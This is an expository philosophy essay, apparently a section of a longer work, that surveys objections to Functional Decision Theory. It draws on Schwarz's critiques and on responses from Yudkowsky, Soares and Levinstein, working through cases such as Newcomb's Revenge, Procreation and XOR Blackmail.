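Schwarz grants that it makes sense to consider how an agent's dispositions affect the problems she will face. He imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime, and who would therefore care that known refusers receive fewer threats. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT "in a world like ours", but this doesn't persuade him that FDT's advice is correct. The result depends on the environment, since someone might offer good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents. What an engineer should build is also a different question from what the agent should do once she has the letter.

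Two bloggers later argued over which of these questions decision theory should answer. Heighn, defending FDT in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, suggests asking which decision theory you would want to run, given that you might face blackmail. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replies that this is the wrong question. According to omnizoid, nobody denies that one-boxers are better off on average, but a decision theory is supposed to say which act is rational, and someone already in the situation cares only about what each act will bring about. Schmied calls the wider debate an impasse and notes that many people think the Less Wrong tradition is attempting something different from academic decision theory.

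That diagnosis fits much of the dispute, but the two sides still disagree about whether the best disposition can lead to an irrational act.

### Newcomb's Revenge and fair problems

Schwarz also denies that a disposition to one-box is clearly the better one to have. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), he describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. You can again take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. This time, a demon has predicted what you would do in the *original* Newcomb problem. She has put a million dollars in the opaque box if you would two-box there, and nothing if you would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since doing so doesn't affect the demon's prediction. People who would two-box in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box leave with $1,000.

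Suppose you face each problem once and the predictions are always right. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 from Newcomb's problem and $1,000 from the revenge version, totaling $1,001,000. A two-boxer gets $1,000 and $1,001,000, totaling $1,002,000. So one-boxing is the better disposition only if you are more likely to face the original problem, and Schwarz sees no reason to assume this without knowing more about the world.

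Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this kind of case. Their paper mentions a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and they grant that FDT agents would lose out. They don't consider this an objection, because someone can always design a problem that penalises the followers of a given theory. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons, but Newcomb's Revenge is not, because its demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem.

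Schwarz doesn't see why this makes Newcomb's Revenge less fair. In both cases, someone has given a million dollars to people with a certain disposition, and it is too late to do anything about it. When a critic asked what would follow if someone punished agents for using CDT, Schwarz replied that this is what happens in Newcomb's problem.

In his referee report, Schwarz had objected to the definition because it doesn't say what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If the standard is evidential, EDT will often outperform FDT, and defenders of EDT will say that this is the right standard. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

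Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. The game seems unfair to her even though it responds only to what the players do, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not know a principled way to construct an equivalent game for other theories.

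The boundary between one problem and another is also unclear. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, and you learn the result before choosing. The combined problem seems fair, since your behaviour in the original problem is now part of it, but FDT doesn't lose in it. When an FDT agent learns that she is in the original problem, she still considers how her output would have affected her payoff if the coin had landed the other way. With perfect predictions, one-boxing is worth an average of $500,500 and two-boxing $501,000, so she two-boxes. Newcomb's Revenge therefore harms FDT agents only if they don't consider the possibility of such a demon when they face the original problem.

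In April 2023, a commenter on Schwarz's post made the more practical argument that people often decide whether to trust you by judging your character, which is like Newcomb's problem, but rarely reward you for being untrustworthy. Schwarz agreed that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money, pleasure or years in prison. But he replied that real people also care about others, integrity and their reputation, and want to punish unfair offers, so an honest person who keeps a promise may be doing what she most wants.

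### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz gives the same answer to an argument from evolution. He accepts that situations structured like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have probably come up often in human history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who cooperate and refuse threats. He replies that evolution could have done this by changing what people want. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, CDT recommends refusing, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him. If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, Schwarz says, silence becomes the dominant option. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make a CDT agent "who cares what happens to others".

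The case for Twinky's silence is slightly weaker than this suggests, because silence is only *weakly* dominant, meaning that it is never worse than confessing and sometimes better. She cares equally about both sentences, so she wants to minimise the total number of years. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if Twinky also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way, so Twinky has no reason to stay silent if she is certain that the clone will confess.

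If she cares slightly less about the clone than about herself, the tie breaks in favor of confessing. Suppose one of the clone's years in prison matters 90% as much to her as one of her own. If the clone confesses, staying silent counts as 10 years to her and confessing counts as 9.5. She will still stay silent if she thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that the clone will too, so strong concern for others usually leads to cooperation but does not guarantee it.

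Defenders of FDT object that Schwarz has changed the problem instead of solving it, since the original story says neither prisoner cares about the other. James added that fixing a decision theory by adjusting people's goals gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for comparing theories. Schwarz replied that he meant to change the problem, because he was describing how to build an agent that does well for itself. He thinks that in many realistic situations an agent who cares about others will do better, even by selfish standards, than one who doesn't. He still thinks a purely selfish Twinky should confess.

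His view of utility explains why he doesn't regard this as cheating. In *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* (2018), Schwarz distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma in money from a true prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs already reflect everything the players care about. If you would rather cooperate because you care about the other player, you are not in a true prisoner's dilemma. In a true one, defecting is better for you whatever the other player does, and Schwarz thinks you ought to defect. FDT's supporters disagree when the other player is your twin.

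Pride is also less selective than FDT. An FDT agent pays blackmailers whose predictions are wrong often enough. If Donald is proud enough to refuse everyone, he will refuse these blackmailers too, and will lose far more money than he saves.

Concern for others doesn't solve every problem of cooperation either. The three pilots already want the same thing, so making them care more about each other would change nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If CDT agents expect one another not to vote, none of them will, and even an altruist has no reason to, since a single vote helps nobody. FDT agents vote because they expect the others to reason as they do. CDT agents could also all vote by following Schwarz's rule that rational agents choose the best equilibrium, but they would then vote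 because of that rule, not because they care about one another.

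## Cases where it is unclear what FDT recommends

James, the commenter who wanted to test decision theories like software, assumed that someone could write FDT as a program. Schwarz replied that "FDT is still only a sketch", whereas CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations.

FDT lacks a way to calculate some of the probabilities it uses. To find out how likely box B is to be full if she one-boxes, an EDT agent divides the probability that she one-boxes and the box is full by the probability that she one-boxes. A CDT agent has to know what her act can influence, and there are several detailed accounts of how to calculate the probability from that. An FDT agent has to suppose that her decision function gives outputs it cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of a satisfactory account of such counterpossible reasoning is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

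### Supposing the impossible

Mathematicians often suppose impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Schwarz notes that they accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd.

In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it doesn't contradicts that fact. Since FDT recommends one-boxing, either FDT recommends one-boxing or box B contains a round square. But we have supposed that FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing, so box B contains a round square. The same steps would show that the box contains a million dollars, and that it is empty. If FDT's suppositions work this way, the theory gives us no way to rank the acts.

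Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if her output were different. The comparison with conjectures works for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what FDT recommends. But their FDT agent Fiona is almost certain that she one-boxes, and she still has to consider what would happen if the output of her function were two-boxing, which is more like asking what else would be true if a proven theorem were false.

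Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. When the agent supposes that the function has an output other than its actual one, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function does not have that output. If she supposes that the output is to two-box, for example, she would have to give probability 1 both to "the output is to two-box" and to "the output is not to two-box", when the two probabilities should add up to 1.

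Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a theorem from James Joyce, which shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will want to maximise expected utility. They say the theorem covers FDT because Joyce leaves open how an agent should think about hypothetical outcomes. Schwarz objects that Joyce still requires the agent's probabilities to stay coherent when it does so. He would like to see such a theorem for FDT, and to know which of CDT's rules for rational preference FDT's defenders reject.

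### A graph supplied in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares would like a way to work out, for any logical statement, what would be the case if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they give the agent a ready-made graph with arrows from her decision function's output to whatever depends on it.

This deals with both of Schwarz's worries inside the model. The graph leaves out the arithmetic that determines the real output, so the supposition contradicts nothing in it, and the resulting probabilities are coherent. But someone first has to decide where the arrows go. We often know how to do this for causal arrows. Researchers can test whether a drug works by giving it to half the patients at random, but nobody can make a mathematical function give a different output and watch what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies from observation and experiment is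 "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) acknowledges that FDT needs an account of impossible suppositions, or a reformulation that avoids them. FDT also needs an account of when two functions are similar enough to vary together, because most predictors don't run an exact copy of the agent. If a predictor runs the agent's own function, her prediction clearly depends on its output. If she looks only at eye colour, because 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, her prediction doesn't depend on the agent's function, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Most realistic predictors fall somewhere between these two cases.

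The dependencies seem unclear in Murder Lesion, one of Levinstein and Soares's own examples, although they say the dependencies are clear in all the problems they discuss. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit. Shooting is worth −30 if you have the lesion and 10 if you don't, and not shooting is worth 0.

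A lesion cannot change the output of a mathematical function, so a description of the case has to include how the lesion and FDT jointly determine what you do. Levinstein and Soares call the case underspecified and offer one possible version, in which a hard-wired impulse sometimes overrides your reasoning. FDT considers only the cases in which it doesn't. In those cases, your chance of having the lesion is 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. They accept that a different act could be correct in other versions.

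Later writers have addressed this gap. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) sets aside FDT's counter-intuitive verdicts and focuses on its need for a theory of counterpossibles. The essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes to "retreat and declare victory" with a version of FDT that ignores counterpossibles entirely and doesn't try to define in the abstract when two algorithms are the same.

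### Which other outputs change

Suppose FDT recommends one act in one problem and a different act in another. If an agent imagines FDT recommending something else in the first problem, it is unclear whether she should assume that its recommendation in the second stays the same. Schwarz warns that if she shouldn't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

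In the transparent boxes case, Yudkowsky and Soares use one variable for the agent's output when she sees a full box and another for her output when she sees an empty box. An agent who sees a full box changes only the first variable. She may be unsure what she would do with an empty box, but this affects the value of one-boxing by at most $10 and the value of two-boxing by at most $990, so it doesn't change her choice.

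Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples works only if the outputs for different inputs change together. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to Fiona but takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. She reasons that next week's decision will be like this week's, so if she goes now she will keep going. But next week she will have different information, including a different date and the memory of this week's visit. If her output for that information stayed fixed, going today would not affect whether she went next week, and she would have no reason to go today. They say that her decisions change together if there are "no relevant differences" between them, but they don't give a general test of relevance.

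Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that avoids part of this problem. In that version, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make, so she settles her responses to full and empty boxes together. They use the simpler version in the paper because they think the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Even with policies, the agent needs to know whose behaviour would change with hers if their beliefs or circumstances were slightly different.

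Supposing that FDT recommends a different act can also require supposing a different past. D, the commenter who described the three autopilots, argued in 2022 that an autopilot following FDT would crash. If it imagined that FDT recommended a different command, it would have to imagine that all three autopilots had already been giving that command in similar circumstances, which would conflict with its instrument readings. Schwarz didn't see at first why this would cause a crash. He later agreed that FDT would probably do badly when the right act depends on the exact details of the actual past and present, but he wanted a simple example to confirm the hunch.

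### Supposing that you are a different kind of agent

When an FDT agent considers refusing blackmail, she mostly imagines situations in which nobody has threatened her, so she has nothing to refuse. If the blackmailer is perfect, she imagines only such situations. Schwarz concludes that FDT cannot simply be CDT with an unusual view of what would happen if you refused, because any such view has to include your refusing. He recommends that the paper drop its claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and say plainly that FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it.

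Yudkowsky and Soares use a calculator comparison to argue that CDT also relies on impossible scenarios. They say that when a CDT agent imagines one-boxing, she imagines a different act but the same output from her decision function. "Who says that?" Schwarz asks. He would have thought that she also imagines her decision function recommending one-boxing, while keeping the contents of the box the same. That scenario is possible if the predictor can make mistakes.

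Schwarz also wonders why FDT needs impossible suppositions at all. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. This supposition might be false, but it isn't impossible, since such agents could exist. They might not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using various other decision functions and copies the one that would bring her the most utility. They argue that this doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, which compares all the others. If she imagines using a one-boxing function while the prediction stays the same, she gains nothing from one-boxing. She gets the result Yudkowsky and Soares want only if she imagines that the predictor's model of her actual function behaves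 like the one-boxing function, which is again impossible.

This argument is less convincing against Schwarz's suggestion. If you had always been the kind of person who one-boxes, a predictor who studied you would probably have noticed and filled the box. Nothing in this scenario is impossible. But someone on the other side of the universe might have independently come to use the same decision function as you. If you had been a different kind of person, she would still have been the same. Under FDT, her choice changes with yours, so Schwarz's suggestion would turn FDT into a different theory.

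### Procreation

Schwarz's Procreation is a case in which this difference matters. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, and she is certain that having one would make her life miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not procreating, there would be a significant chance that she would not exist, and she would much rather be miserable than not exist.

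Let a happy life be worth 1, a miserable life 0.4 and no life 0. Suppose there is a 70% chance that her father's choice followed the same function as hers, and that otherwise he would have had her anyway. As Schwarz reads FDT, she compares these outcomes:

| Output she supposes | Father followed the same function (70%) | Father did not (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procreate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
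| Do not procreate | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

She therefore has the child. With these values, she does so whenever the chance that her father followed the same function is above 60%. CDT and EDT both recommend remaining childless, which is worth 1 instead of 0.4, because she already exists and nothing she does can change that or give her evidence against it. The case resembles the transparent boxes, except that nobody has predicted anything and her father was just making his own decision.

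James called the situation impossible. The agent's existence depends on her father's choice, but his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way, so he would have remained childless. A commenter made a similar argument about whole families in 2019. If every ancestor had a child only because his own father had faced the same choice, there must have been a first ancestor who lacked this reason. He would have had no children, so none of his descendants could exist.

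Schwarz replied to James that the woman only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and she may be wrong. This also answers the argument about ancestors, since the family could have started with someone who wasn't following FDT. He added that CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox. He was willing to be corrected about FDT, but would need to see the theory properly applied.

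Nobody can work out what FDT recommends in Schwarz's procreation case without a graph showing how the agent's output is connected to her father's. If her father had no similar worry about his own existence, his decision function received different information from hers. FDT recommends remaining childless if his output stays fixed when she imagines a different one for herself, and having the child if the two outputs change together. Schwarz takes FDT's supposition to cover everyone who follows the theory. That reading is natural, but the gym and transparent-box cases show that the FDT paper doesn't always connect outputs in the same way.

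In January 2022, another commenter accepted that FDT recommends procreating but thought the comparison with CDT was unfair. The commenter said that a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between no life and a bad one. But this is true only if you already evaluate the options as FDT does, because both women exist, have the same kind of father, and would be happy if they had no children.

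A defender of FDT could change the case so that fathers always follow the same theory as their daughters. With the numbers above, CDT agents would then average 0.3 and FDT agents 0.4, counting those who are never born. That would bring back the dispute over whether to count people who never face the choice. In the original case, Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

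### Fred's nine dollars

In May 2020, Schwarz restated a case about a dog walker that D had suggested earlier. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She can't take it from him or harm him if he refuses, but she convinces him that before paying him, she read the FDT paper, concluded that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and was so amused by this that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid.

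Fred has $20 and can keep it all. But if he follows FDT, he reasons that he ends up with $11 if FDT recommends returning $9 to Alice and $10 if it doesn't, so he returns the $9. If Alice might have misjudged what FDT recommends, and asks for money back only after paying in full, he should still return it as long as the chance that she judged correctly is above 10/11, or about 91%.

The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with $11 and $9 in place of the million and the thousand. D thought the usual story makes one-boxing attractive because it offers a large gift and seems to punish greed. Here the money is already Fred's wages. D also asked how Fred should combine his supposition with what he can see, and whether he should "hallucinate" a smaller sum in his wallet when he considers keeping the money.

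Yudkowsky and Soares's answer for the transparent boxes applies here too, so Fred would imagine the smaller sum while still believing that he has $20. Fred's case adds a difficulty, because Alice only worked out what the theory recommends and may never have studied Fred. On Schwarz's alternative, Fred would suppose only that he was a different kind of person, in which case Alice might well have paid the same amount on Monday.

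### Whether CDT and EDT plainly fail

An incomplete theory might still be worth pursuing if the complete ones were clearly wrong. Schwarz denies that philosophers agree that they are, and he finds the paper's criticisms of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. The paper relies on medical cases like the smoking lesion to criticize EDT. Schwarz replies that Ahmed and Huw Price, who both defend EDT, have argued convincingly that such cases would have to be highly unusual. The paper also claims that an EDT agent who is certain she will do something must do it, because the alternatives have probability zero and so their value is undefined. Schwarz answers that many philosophers think the value of such acts can be defined, and that an undefined value is not lower than every number.

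The main case against EDT in the public version of the paper is XOR Blackmail, which Schwarz doesn't discuss in his post. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter if either the house is clean and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains this rule.

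Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is clean and refusing would prove that it has termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't get rid of termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because her output affects in which cases she receives the letter but not whether she has termites.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the advantage of refusing at $1,000, whatever the chance of termites. This is slightly too high, because if the agent's output for the letter is to pay and the house has termites, no letter arrives and she pays nothing. If the chance of termites is *p*, refusing saves her $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, or $990 if *p* is 1%. The published calculation counts her as paying whenever her output is to pay. Schwarz warned about this step, since supposing that FDT recommends an act is different from supposing that someone performs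 it.

The correction doesn't rescue EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the usual defences, which appeal to the agent's knowledge of her own desires or intentions, don't either. A defender of EDT could still insist that the agent should pay, since everyone who refuses has termites and no one who pays does. A causal decision theorist can call that a mistake without accepting FDT, because CDT also recommends refusing.

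Levinstein and Soares argue against CDT with a case from Ahmed. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. His predictions are perfect unless you buy a truly random coin for $1 and let it decide, which gives you a 50% chance of survival. Your life is worth $1,000 to you. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she always thinks at least one city offers a 50% or better chance of survival, worth $500 or more. Buying the coin is worth only $499, so she doesn't buy it, although she knows that without it she will certainly die.

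Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin, though they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong, and that he knows of no case in which CDT, "properly spelled out", gives a problematic verdict. The qualification matters because he himself worries in *Why would you do that?* about how to spell CDT out. But CDT's defenders have several detailed formulations, while FDT's defenders are still looking for one that tells an agent how to draw the graph.
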